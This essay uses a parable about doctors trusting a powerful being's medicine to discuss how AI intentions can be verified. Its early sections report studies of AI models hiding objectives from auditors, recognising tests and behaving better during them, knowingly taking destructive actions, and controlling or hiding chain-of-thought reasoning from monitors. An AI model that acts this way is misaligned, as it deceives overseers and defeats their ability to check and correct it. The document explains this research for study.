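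Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its inner workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams and one model are a small sample, and the training data contained documents that described the flaws.

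A larger experiment was less encouraging about examining models' inner workings. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model, using a different set of tools each time, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

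| What the investigator could use | How often it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes many varied openings for the model to complete as plain text | 58.0% |

The best tools in the experiment got the models to produce text in unusual ways, for instance by having them write the user's side of a conversation. Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity helped with some models, but did worse on average than these. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to make good use of a tool, even when it had turned up relevant evidence.

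The tools' success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been hidden. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. But most of the benefit of the best tools disappeared on models that had learned it from example conversations and had also gone through the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. A malicious developer would presumably choose whatever method was hardest to detect.

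A clean audit is therefore modest evidence. Suppose an audit detects 58% of hidden aims and wrongly flags 5% of well-meaning models. If we start out 70% confident that a model means well, a clean audit should raise our confidence to about 84%. With a detection rate of 35.5%, it would rise to only about 77%. These figures overstate the audit's reliability, because the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Also, not every hidden behaviour was a harmful aim, since a model that flatters people may not mean them any harm.

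### When the model can tell that it is a test

Bostrom's treacherous turn requires an AI that can judge when behaving well serves its goals. The simpler ability to recognise tests would already spoil much of the evidence they provide.

In 2025 the research organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's model o3 not to act covertly, for example by withholding information that its users needed. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be under test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

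Later models often recognise tests. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in a Brazilian business magazine, OpenAI studied six models in November 2026. In one test, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In real work with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the figure was 4.6% to 23.5%.

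The gap means that the models can to some extent tell tests from real work, which makes test results hard to use. The lower figures are slightly reassuring, because a model that sometimes mistakes real work for a test can't be sure that nobody is checking. Even a model with bad intentions would therefore have a reason to behave during real work, but only as long as it keeps making this mistake.

Counting written suspicions also misses the ones a model doesn't write down. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness in its model Claude Mythos 5, and said the model did not always put it into words. Researchers can look for unspoken awareness by examining a model's internal activity. *Section 4a*, a summary of one of Anthropic's safety reports, says it appeared in about 29% of the conversations in an audit.

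Internal evidence can also show whether a model behaves differently because it is aware of being tested. In April 2026, Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Opus 4.7 that was associated with being tested, and the model became more deceptive. If its good conduct had depended only on its aims, suppressing this activity should have made no difference.

The report on Mythos 5 includes a more direct finding about what goes on inside a model. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and Anthropic's analysis indicated that it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. An observer who saw only the actions might have attributed them to incompetence. The finding does not establish the model's ultimate aim, since someone may knowingly break a rule out of eagerness to help.

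### What written reasoning reveals

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a *chain of thought*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended reading this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the method is imperfect and might be fragile.

The agent writes its own chain of thought, so the text is evidence outside the agent's control only if the agent can't freely choose what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave some support for the view that models can't, reporting that the leading ones had little ability to shape the text on purpose.

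By September the position had changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT‑6 Astra reported that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came from tests in which OpenAI had told it to, so that evidence shows ability rather than intention. But according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's standard evaluations also found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than earlier models' had.

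OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Either better aims or better concealment could explain the drop. OpenAI has other reasons for thinking that Astra's aims improved, including changes to its training. But the same report gives a reason to discount the flags to the extent that they depended on what Astra wrote.

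Reports about other models were more favourable. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning was a good reflection of what it then did. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique published the following month, pointed out that reading the text can't catch reasoning that never appears in it. The critique argued that some of Anthropic's conclusions were more confident than its methods justified, but did not claim that the model was unsafe.

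Earlier experiments had shown that models can fail to mention what influenced their answers. Exame describes one from April 2025, in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that it is harsh to judge an explanation unfaithful for failing to mention a hint, because the hint may still shape the steps that the model writes down. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures.

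A plausible explanation may even make violations harder to catch. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT‑6.2 Astra, look for violations in the records of another, GPT‑6 Astra. The monitoring model missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not say how many records were involved or why the result got worse. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would have missed from the actions alone.

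According to reports from the end of 2026, a model's written reasoning is likely to become less useful for monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT‑6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT‑6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading this kind of monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for causes and found that better initial training and some design changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it does write, as can training on text produced by other models. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but predict that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent. In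 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

In the terms of the medicine argument, *f* is rising towards *g*. When models couldn't control their written reasoning, an ill-meaning one would often have revealed its intentions there, so innocent reasoning was good evidence that a model meant well. That evidence weakens as models gain more control, even if no model has yet used that control to hide anything.

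### Who controls the instruments?

A scan of a model's internal activity doesn't rely on what the model writes. But for most AI models, the company that made the model also builds the scanner, runs it and reports the results.

The company that builds a model also decides how much of its reasoning people can read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at a design called a looped Transformer. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

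Outside inspectors depend on the company too. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process Astra's full reasoning. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family might have similar blind spots. The critique of Opus 4.8's system card raised the same worry about Anthropic, whose evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated. If an AI does the inspecting, people also need a reason to trust that AI.

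Evidence from inside the agent's mind doesn't help the doctors, because a being that can forge a patient's scan can also forge a scan of its own mind. If an agent has less control over the world, the problem becomes whether to trust the people who hold the instruments. That change can help, because we can get ordinary evidence about those people. For example, a court can seize a company's records, an employee can speak out, or a rival laboratory can repeat a measurement.

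The benefit of a second instrument depends on its independence from the first. Suppose a scanner always detects bad intentions unless it has been rigged, and there is a 20% chance that someone has rigged it to show good intentions regardless. If we start out 70% confident that a machine's intentions are good, a clean reading should raise our confidence to about 92%. A clean reading from a second scanner with the same risk, made and run by people unconnected with the first, should raise it to about 98%. If one company supplied both scanners and would have rigged either both or neither, the second reading would leave our confidence at 92%.

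## Would good intentions be enough if we were sure of them?

Even if a scanner that nobody could rig made the doctors certain that the being means well, they would still have to decide whether to prescribe its medicine. The chance that the being means harm would be zero, so the formula for the chance that the medicine is good would reduce to *a*, the chance that the medicine is good if the being means well.

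### Three ways to mean well and do harm

The being may not know, for example, that one patient in five has a gene that turns the medicine into a poison. It may lack skill, so that it knows which molecule would cure the cancer but makes a slightly different one. Or it may be sincerely mistaken about what is good for people. In that case the medicine does exactly what the being planned. It cures the cancer and also takes away the patients' ability to grieve, because the being thinks grief is a disease.

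In *Uneasy Virtue*, Julia Driver (2001) quotes a passage in which Aristotle compares a good natural character without intelligence to a mighty body that moves without sight and falls heavily. Driver's own example is a naturally generous person who gives even to people who should not receive. Such a person lacks what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to weigh a particular situation and decide well. He thought virtue makes the aim right and practical wisdom finds the means, and that nobody can be good in the full sense without both. If the doctors knew the being was good in this full sense, they would already know it was competent, but they could not infer this from a scan that showed only kind aims.

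Suppose there is an 80% chance that the being knows enough about human bodies. If it does, there is a 75% chance that it can make the medicine it has in mind, and if it can, a 70% chance that this medicine is good for people. Then *a* is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7, or 42%. If a good medicine would save 10,000 lives and a bad one would do as much harm as 10,000 deaths, prescribing the being's medicine would on average do as much harm as 1,600 deaths. The doctors should refuse the medicine, even though they are sure the being is kind.

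They would do better with a more capable being whose intentions they were unsure of. Its medicine would have about a 70% chance of being good if they were only 70% sure it meant well, but put *a* at 95% and *b*, the chance that an ill-meaning being's medicine is good, at 10%.

If the being did not tamper with the trial, a clean result could rule out ignorance and lack of skill and raise *a* from 42% to 70%. But even a kind being can have a reason to fake the result if it is mistaken about what is good for us. If it knows that patients would refuse a medicine that ended grief, it may hide that effect because it believes the medicine would benefit them.

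### Kindness without consent

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis worried about human rulers with this fault in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*. He attacks the theory that punishing people because they deserve it is mere revenge, and that the only good reasons to punish are to deter others or to cure the offender. Lewis argues that this theory removes the limits on what rulers may do. A court that punishes a thief as he deserves gives him a fixed sentence, but experts trying to cure him will hold him until they are satisfied that he is cured. Only another expert can dispute that judgment, whereas anybody can object that a sentence is harsher than the thief deserves.

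Lewis thinks even good people who acted consistently on the theory would be as cruel and unjust as the greatest tyrants. He says it may be better to live under robber barons than under "omnipotent moral busybodies". A robber baron may one day have enough money, but "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end", because their consciences approve.

Lewis also describes how such rulers could come to fake evidence. If a punishment only has to deter, punishing an innocent man works as well as punishing a guilty one, provided the public thinks he is guilty, and a modern state can easily fake a trial. Rulers who had given up the idea that punishment must be deserved would see nothing wicked in this. Prisoners would have a reason to fake too, and Lewis imagines one who learns to fake recovery. His captors would count him as a success and go on using a treatment that doesn't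 work.

The comparison with robber barons overlooks that a well-meaning tyrant, unlike a robber baron, has a reason to stop when he learns that he is hurting people. How much this helps depends on how he interprets his victims' protests. He may stop soon if he takes them as evidence that he is wrong, but if he sees them as symptoms of the condition he is trying to cure, they give him more reason to continue.

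Lewis objects mainly to force. Babbage, in *C. S. Lewis and the Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, quotes a letter to T. S. Eliot in which Lewis calls it "vile tyranny" to impose a cure on a man who doesn't deserve it. A being that told patients everything its medicine would do, and let them refuse it, could do much less harm if it was wrong about what was good for them. The doctors could ask it to promise both, but even a kind being might not agree.

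### Good products from bad aims

An agent with bad aims can also produce good results. Driver imagines a species called Mutors, whose children live twice as long if somebody beats them when they are 5.57 years old. A few Mutors, the "beaters", intensely want to beat children of exactly that age. They do it purely for enjoyment, and parents bring their children to them.

In *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*, Hartman (2015) discusses this case and a more familiar one of Driver's, about a doctor who vaccinates children only for income or her colleagues' esteem. Parents will choose her if she gives the least painful injections in town.

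The selfish doctor is indifferent to the children rather than malicious, and her good work depends on other people being able to judge it. If nobody could tell a vaccine from salt water, she could earn the same money with salt water. The beaters would keep helping even if nobody could check, because the thing they enjoy lengthens the children's lives.

This difference matters when an agent can forge results. A wish for a good reputation would not lead the being to make a real cure, because it could get the reputation with fake scans, but a need for healthy people might. Suppose it wants the whole population to work in its mines for 40 years. Sick miners dig badly even if their scans look healthy, so the being needs a medicine that works, and the doctors might put *b* at 90%. The medicine would then be more than twice as likely to work as the one from the kind but muddled being, but the patients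 would have to work in the mines.

Whether this medicine is a good product depends on how much of the being's plan we consider. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill discusses a similar example from a clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies. A man jumps into the sea to escape a tyrant, who saves him from drowning in order to torture him. Mill replies that the rescue is only the first step of an act far more atrocious than leaving the man to drown. The cure is likewise the first step in enslaving a country. The doctors could be right that the medicine works and still regret prescribing it.

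### When nothing stands in the agent's way

A weak agent's results depend on many things besides its aims. Hartman retells Ben Bradley's story of Lucky, a malicious man who never hurts anyone because he coughs whenever he is about to insult people and birds fly into the path of his bullets. Kind people can also fail to help because they have bad luck or lack the money.

Such accidents matter less as an agent's knowledge and power grow. If Lucky controlled the birds, he would hit his targets. An ill-meaning being with unlimited power would not need healthy miners, because it could get the ore without them. The table's figures for limited power are those used above for the kind being, with an invented *b* of 30% because a weak poisoner often fails.

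| The being's power | *a* if it is right about our good | *b* | *a* with a 30% chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Very great | 93% | 5% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% |

In the first two columns of percentages, learning that the being means well rather than ill raises the chance of a good medicine from 30% to 60% if its power is limited. If its power is unlimited, the chance rises from zero to 100%, so its intentions determine the result. This is the strongest argument for judging by intentions, and it applies to exactly the kind of agent whose results nobody can check.

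Yudkowsky and others turned a similar thought into advice for AI designers. In the omnipotence test, as Arbital describes it, designers suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the AI would then do harm, they should treat this as a bug, even if they never expect it to have such power. NASA's engineers would likewise fix a program that would make a rocket explode during a rare alignment of four planets, even if the next alignment was a century away.

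The test distinguishes an AI that has no harmful aims from one that has them but is too weak to act on them. It also affects which precautions designers should rely on. Programmers could watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button, but this assumes they can react in time. Arbital's alternative is an AI that detects such gains itself and pauses until somebody approves their use. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are a backup in case the design fails.

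A commenter called Paul doubted that an AI made of many parts must remain safe even if one part became all-knowing and the others did not. He thought this requirement ambitious, and he did not expect such large differences in power to arise unnoticed. The reply in Arbital's comments was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down. Another commenter pointed out that Paul had called the situation unlikely but had not said it would be safe. They disagree about how far designers can trust a prediction that something won't happen. Paul thought it possible to say fairly precisely how large a difference in power would be safe.

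An AI can pass the test without having good intentions. If it shuts down whenever it gains unexpected power, it does no harm, but it doesn't cure anyone. Nobody can run the test by giving a machine unlimited power and watching what it does. Designers have to work out the answer from what they know of the design, which the doctors can't do because they have no design to study.

Even unlimited power would not correct mistaken values. In the last column of the table, *a* rises only to 70%, because perfect knowledge of human bodies and perfect skill only help the being end grief more efficiently. It might know exactly how much people would object and still do it. Knowing everything would correct its values only if such knowledge also made it good. Swinburne argued that this is true of God, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it need not be true of every being.

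The bet can get worse even as *a* rises. Suppose the all-powerful being puts its medicine into the water supply. It can still save only the 10,000 people who have cancer, but if it is wrong about their good, it now does as much harm as 100,000 deaths. If *a* is 70%, the average result is as bad as 23,000 deaths, compared with 1,600 when the being was weaker and *a* was only 42%. If it could also do ten times as much good when it is right, it would be an excellent bet at 70%.

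Real agents would also fall short of the limit. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking at 100 times human speed, and says that even this AI would not be omniscient. It would presumably make few of the mistakes people make about medicines. But it might attempt much harder things, and nobody else could tell how often it failed.

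### Is the agent good if the product is bad?

Suppose the kind being's medicine turns out to be harmful. Philosophers disagree about whether the being itself could still be good.

The medieval philosopher Peter Abelard thought only the intention counts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard*, two men each have the money to build shelters for the poor and intend to do so, but a thief robs one of them before he can build. Abelard thought it insane to call the other man better, because wealth could then make people morally better. In *On Sin*, he says the same act by the same man can be good at one time and bad at another, because his intention has changed. He compares this to the statement that Socrates is sitting, which becomes false when Socrates stands up, though the statement itself has not changed.

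Abelard applied this even to the people who crucified Christ. He argued that they did not sin if they sincerely believed it was right, and would have sinned by acting against their consciences. But he did not think sincerity was enough for goodness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard (1079—1142)*, he defined moral goodness as intending to show love of God and neighbour, and being correct in that intention. A being that sincerely wanted to end grief could therefore be blameless without being good. It would not be blameless if it had been negligent, for instance by never asking patients what they wanted.

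Abelard accepted that only God can judge people morally, because nobody else can see their intentions. He thought that human courts have another purpose. His example is a poor woman who accidentally smothers her baby while trying to keep it warm. He would punish her, though she meant only good, so that other mothers take more care. Lewis would call that an injustice, because it punishes a woman who doesn't deserve it in order to keep other people safe.

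Immanuel Kant also held that a good will is good whatever it achieves. As Hartman describes his view, virtue is a disposition to do one's duty out of respect for the moral law, and it does not depend on consequences. If the being acted from such a will, it would be just as good even if every patient died. Kant's view would still give patients no reason to take the medicine.

Mill separates judging the agent from judging the act. In the chapter *What Utilitarianism Is*, he says that actions are wrong to the extent that they tend to produce unhappiness. Yet in the chapter's footnote about the tyrant, he says that the morality of an action depends entirely on the *intention*, meaning what the agent wills to do. These claims are hard to reconcile, but one possible reading is that the intention determines which act a person is performing, and the tendency of that act determines whether it is right.

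Mill defines a *motive* as the feeling that makes someone will an act. If a loving doctor and a greedy one both intend to vaccinate a child, they perform the same act, and it is equally right. Mill adds that the motive makes a great difference to what we should think of the doctor, especially if it shows a lasting disposition likely to produce useful or hurtful actions. On this account, a being that ended grief out of love for people would have an admirable motive but would probably do wrong.

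Driver holds that even an agent's virtue depends on results. Hartman and Bronson explain in *Consequentialism and Virtue* that she counts a character trait as a virtue if it systematically produces more good than bad in the actual world, including its long-term effects and its effects in other people who have it. For her, good intentions matter because they usually lead to good results, but a trait can be a virtue without good intentions.

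On this view, the beaters' love of beating children is a virtue. Driver feels that it isn't, but thinks the feeling is unreliable because we judge the Mutors by associations formed among humans, where people who enjoy hurting children do terrible harm and useful traits nearly always go with good intentions. Hartman replies that this explanation is as hard to support as it is to refute, and that the beaters' trait could be a virtue only of an inferior kind, like smelling so pleasant that people stop quarrelling. Ordinary opinion gives Driver some support, since Hartman and Bronson cite experiments by Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely, who found in 2013 that people without philosophical training cared more about whether a trait did good than about the intentions behind it.

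### What a perfect view of the agent's mind would settle

Suppose the doctors can read the being's mind perfectly but still can't see what its medicine does. A follower of Kant among them has everything she needs to judge the being. A follower of Mill can judge its motive but may not know whether giving people this medicine is right. A follower of Driver can see that the being is disposed to be kind, but can't say whether that kindness is a virtue without knowing its usual effects, which even the being might not know.

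Driver could reply that other people's kindness counts too, and that human kindness has a good record that anyone can examine. But she thinks a trait can be a virtue in one context and a vice in another. Her examples include Jane Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, who notices people's good qualities and is blind to their faults. This makes her pleasant company in rural England, but in Nazi Germany it would keep her from noticing the injustices around her. A nurse's kindness may do good partly because patients can refuse her help. The doctors can't assume that kindness works as well in a being that can change what patients want. If the being is the only agent in its context, only its own results count, and those are hidden.

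Driver could still be right when results are hidden, since a trait could be a virtue without anyone knowing it. But hidden results weaken one of her reasons for considering only a trait's actual effects. According to Hartman and Bronson, she ignores what a trait would do in other possible circumstances because moral evaluation has a practical purpose and those circumstances have little practical importance. If no one can find out what a trait actually does, a judgement based on its actual effects has little practical use either.

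A related problem is *moral luck*, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous. We seem to judge people partly by things they can't control. Suppose two men drive equally recklessly and only one hits and kills a pedestrian. Julia Driver has argued that the man who hits the pedestrian commits the more serious wrong, but that both men deserve the same blame. If she is right, observers who saw both men driving could decide how much to blame them without knowing that anyone had died, though they couldn't say how serious each man's wrongdoing was. Likewise, the doctors could blame two equally careless beings equally without knowing whose medicine had killed someone.

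Bradley and Hartman would reduce the role of luck in Driver's theory by also counting what a trait does in similar possible circumstances. Lucky's malice would then be a vice, because in most such circumstances his bullets would hit someone. This change helps the doctors only partly, because they know what malice usually does in people but not what kindness usually does in a very powerful being.

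Another proposal is to judge the agent by the consequences it expects instead of those that occur. The doctors could then judge the being's character from its mind alone, much as Kant's follower does. But a being that sincerely expected everyone to be happier without grief would pass this test, and the doctors would still need to find out whether it was right.

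## If nobody could ever tell, does the outcome still matter?

So far, the doctors' difficulty has been that they can't discover a fact about the medicine. Someone could object that if the medicine appears to cure perfectly and the appearance lasts forever, there is no fact beyond that appearance to discover. If the patients feel well and live to old age, and no test anyone could ever run shows anything wrong, it is hard to say what the doctors are mistaken about.

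### Flowers made of paper

The American philosopher O. K. Bouwsma raised this objection to Descartes in a comic story, "Descartes' Evil Genius" (1949), which the blog post *Bouwsma* (2019) quotes at length. Descartes's deceiver, the evil genius, first tries to fool a young man called Tom by making a world entirely out of paper, including Tom's flowers and his girlfriend Milly. Tom finds out because he knows the difference between flowers and paper.

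The genius then tries a more thorough deception. He destroys everything, including the paper, and gives Tom exactly the experiences he would have had if nothing had changed. Tom smells the flowers, kisses Milly and suspects nothing. Because nobody can appreciate the trick, the genius whispers doubts to Tom and finally explains it. He puts the flowers in front of a mirror. The flowers in the mirror are a "thin" illusion, because Tom can see them but can't touch or smell them. The flowers in front of it are a "thick" illusion, because Tom can see, touch and smell them, but the genius finds nothing there with an extra sense he calls "cerpicio".

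Tom answers that the genius means something different by "flowers" and "illusion" than people do. The genius has destroyed whatever he perceived with his extra sense, but what people call flowers are still on the table. Tom tells him, "you must learn the language of those you are to deceive".

More broadly, the blogger argues that a sceptic who says everything may be an illusion must already know how illusions differ from reality. I don't think this knowledge undercuts the doubt. A shopkeeper may know exactly what a forged banknote is and still be unable to tell whether the note in her hand is one.

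Tom's own reply is harder to answer. Suppose a patient takes the medicine, feels no pain, lives another 40 years and leaves a body in which no pathologist could find a tumour. If the being then announced that he had had cancer all along, in a sense that only it could perceive, the doctors could fairly say that this is not what they mean by cancer. A fake that thorough would be a cure. But the doctors suspect a much simpler deception, in which the being forged the scans and left the tumours where they were. A forged scan, like a paper flower, can be detected, because the patient still dies of the disease. If the being also hides his death, the doctors may never find out, but he will still have died.

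### Chairs made of bits

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, reaches a conclusion close to Bouwsma's by another route. He considers the hypothesis that he has spent his whole life in a *matrix*, his term for a computer simulation of a world. He argues that this hypothesis amounts to claiming that computation underlies physics, that our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it, and that beings outside physical space created it. Any of these claims might be true, but none would mean that there are no chairs. If physicists learned that atoms consist of bits, they would have discovered something surprising about chairs, much as they did with quantum mechanics. Similarly, a woman who has always lived in a matrix is right to think that she has hair, because her word "hair" has always referred to simulated hair.

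For Chalmers, it matters how the evil genius works, because he rejects the philosopher George Berkeley's view that appearance is reality. If the genius keeps a whole world in his head to decide what Tom should see next, Tom's flowers exist and consist of the genius's thoughts. The flowers would not exist if Tom's experiences had no cause and fitted together by luck.

Chalmers's conclusion offers the doctors little comfort, because it depends on how long the simulation has lasted and how much it covers. If a scientist in Tucson connected a man to a simulation yesterday, and the man now thinks he is in a Las Vegas casino, he is wrong, because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the real city. Chalmers also thinks that Truman, the film character who unknowingly grows up on a television set, is worse off than people in a lifelong matrix. Truman is right about the table in front of him but wrong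 about nearly everything further away. The doctors learned the word "tumour" from ordinary tumours, years before the being appeared. If it now shows them staged scans, their belief that the tumours have gone is false in the same way as the man's belief that he is in Las Vegas.

Chalmers adds that some words, including "friend" and "experience", can't change their meaning the way "hair" does. A simulated chair may be a perfectly good chair, but if the woman in the matrix believes her friends are conscious, she is right only if they really are.

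### The experience machine

Tom may still have what he calls flowers, but presumably he wanted Milly to love him, not just the feeling that she did. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a 1989 version in which users connect for life and forget that they did. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and anyone may use one, so nobody has to stay outside to look after other people.

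Most people say they would not connect to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate whatever life they chose. In a survey that Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% refused, and 71% refused in a survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven that used a shorter version of the scenario. Many philosophers took such refusals to refute the theory that only experiences make a person's life go well or badly. They thought the best explanation of the refusals was that contact with reality is worth having for its own sake.

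Felipe De Brigard tested that explanation by reversing the choice in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. De Brigard put this choice to 72 American undergraduates in three groups, telling each group something different about their real lives.

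| What the students learned about their real lives | Chose to disconnect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% |

If the students had cared only about pleasant experiences, nearly all the future millionaires should have left. If they had cared about reality as much as the answers to Nozick's question suggest, far more than half of the uninformed group should have left too. De Brigard attributes the results to *status quo bias*, the tendency to keep what one already has. People prefer to stay where they are, or where they imagine they are, whether that is outside the machine or inside it. He concludes that refusals of Nozick's machine are not evidence that people value being in touch with reality.

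The groups were small, and bias isn't the only possible explanation. A student who disconnected would have good reason to hesitate, because she would lose every friend she had ever had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13%, but that figure may reflect how people feel about prison more than how they feel about reality. Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. Of those asked, 55% chose the machine for her.

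These results weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't establish the opposite view, despite the title of De Brigard's 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*. More than half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives still chose reality, with no promise that it would be pleasant.

Other philosophers avoid the question of switching by comparing two whole lives. Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. His life seems to have gone worse than that of a man who had identical experiences and whose family did love him. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement distorts such comparisons. People may rate a life outside a machine more highly because it also does some good in the world.

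### Patients who know

The doctors don't need to settle most of this dispute, because other people will take the medicine. Even someone who thinks only experiences matter has to count the patients' experiences.

Suppose the medicine leaves patients paralysed and in constant pain, while the being controls their faces and voices so that they smile and thank the nurses. The patients know they are suffering, even though no doctor will ever find out. Tom could say that a flower is just what people see, touch and smell, but nobody can say that a patient's pain is just what doctors observe.

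The being could go further and hurt each patient for an hour every night, then erase the memory by morning. The patients would sincerely report that they were well, and no one could ever discover otherwise, but each would still have suffered for 365 hours a year. Likewise, the suffering that the AI hides in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* is just as severe even though the inspector will never reach it.

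If the doctors ignored any harm that outsiders could never detect, they would have no objection to the paralysing medicine. An ill-meaning being could also satisfy them just by hiding the harm well enough.

This reply doesn't cover losses that nobody feels. The medicine that ends grief might leave every patient contented, and a doctor who objected to it would still need to answer Nozick's question of what matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

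### Worlds whose badness nobody could explain

*Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (Armstrong, 2019) considers an extreme case of hidden badness. A *hellworld* is a world of very low value by our own standards, such as one in which someone tortures large numbers of simulated people. Armstrong points out that a hellworld could look irresistibly good. He then asks whether one could be bad in a way that nobody could ever describe to us, or at least could never summarise. At first he says it seems that this must be possible, but he later finds such worlds implausible.

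In his example of torture, the doctors would understand the sentence "your patients are in agony" perfectly well, but they would have no way to find out whether it is true.

A wrong can be very complex and still be describable. A country could have ten million laws, each of which looks fair, but which together ensure that nobody born poor can ever own anything. No citizen could read them all, but someone who had could describe their effect in one sentence, even if checking it took several lifetimes.

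An indescribable hellworld would have to be bad by our values in a way that no explanation could convey. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Kaj Sotala takes up the point that a hellworld is a world against our values, and that our values are underdefined and changeable. This makes the idea hard to define. If no explanation could convince us that a world is bad, it is unclear why the values it violates should count as ours. But a very long explanation might change our values. If we agreed at the end that the world was terrible, we couldn't be sure whether we had learned something about it or our values had changed.

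Armstrong suggests that an AI could help even without a single agreed statement of what we value. It could list the plausible statements and say which of them would make a given world a hellworld. We would need to be able to trust the list, and Armstrong is very sceptical of getting an AI that makes this possible. He thinks that anyone who built one would probably already have solved the problem of making AI friendly. Indescribable flaws would also be a problem for debate between AI systems, since an honest debater can win only if the judge can understand the flaw it points out.

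### Two travellers on one road

Some outcomes are hidden now but will be known later. *Theology and Verification* (Hick, 1960) describes two men walking along the only road there is. One believes that it leads to a Celestial City, and treats the pleasant stretches as encouragement and the hard ones as training. The other believes that it leads nowhere, and takes the journey as it comes. Both expect the same things along the way, so nothing that happens before the end of the road can settle their disagreement. But when they turn the last corner, it will be clear that one of them was right all along.

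Hick was answering philosophers who asked what experience could ever count for or against the existence of God. He argues that a claim can be factual even if it can be tested only after death. Such a test may be able to confirm the claim but not disprove it, because people will find out if they survive death, but nobody will be there to find out if they don't.

Life after death wouldn't be enough to confirm that God exists, because, as Hick admits, an atheist who woke up in a new body might think it a surprising fact of nature. He also sees that people could observe more power or goodness than they had met before, but not *unlimited* power or goodness. In his specifically Christian solution, people would recognise the kingdom of God by finding Christ reigning there, and would then have good reason to believe what Christ had taught about God.

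A powerful enough deceiver could stage this too. Hick grants that the experience would not be a logical proof, but says that the mere possibility of error is no reason for doubt. That seems right for a traveller with no reason to suspect a deceiver, but the doctors have a reason, because they know what their being can forge. Hick allowed elsewhere that a direct meeting with an all-powerful and wholly evil being would refute belief in a loving God. Such a meeting would probably be more informative than a happy arrival at the Celestial City, because an evil being has an obvious motive to fake the City, while it is hard to think why a good one would fake a hell.

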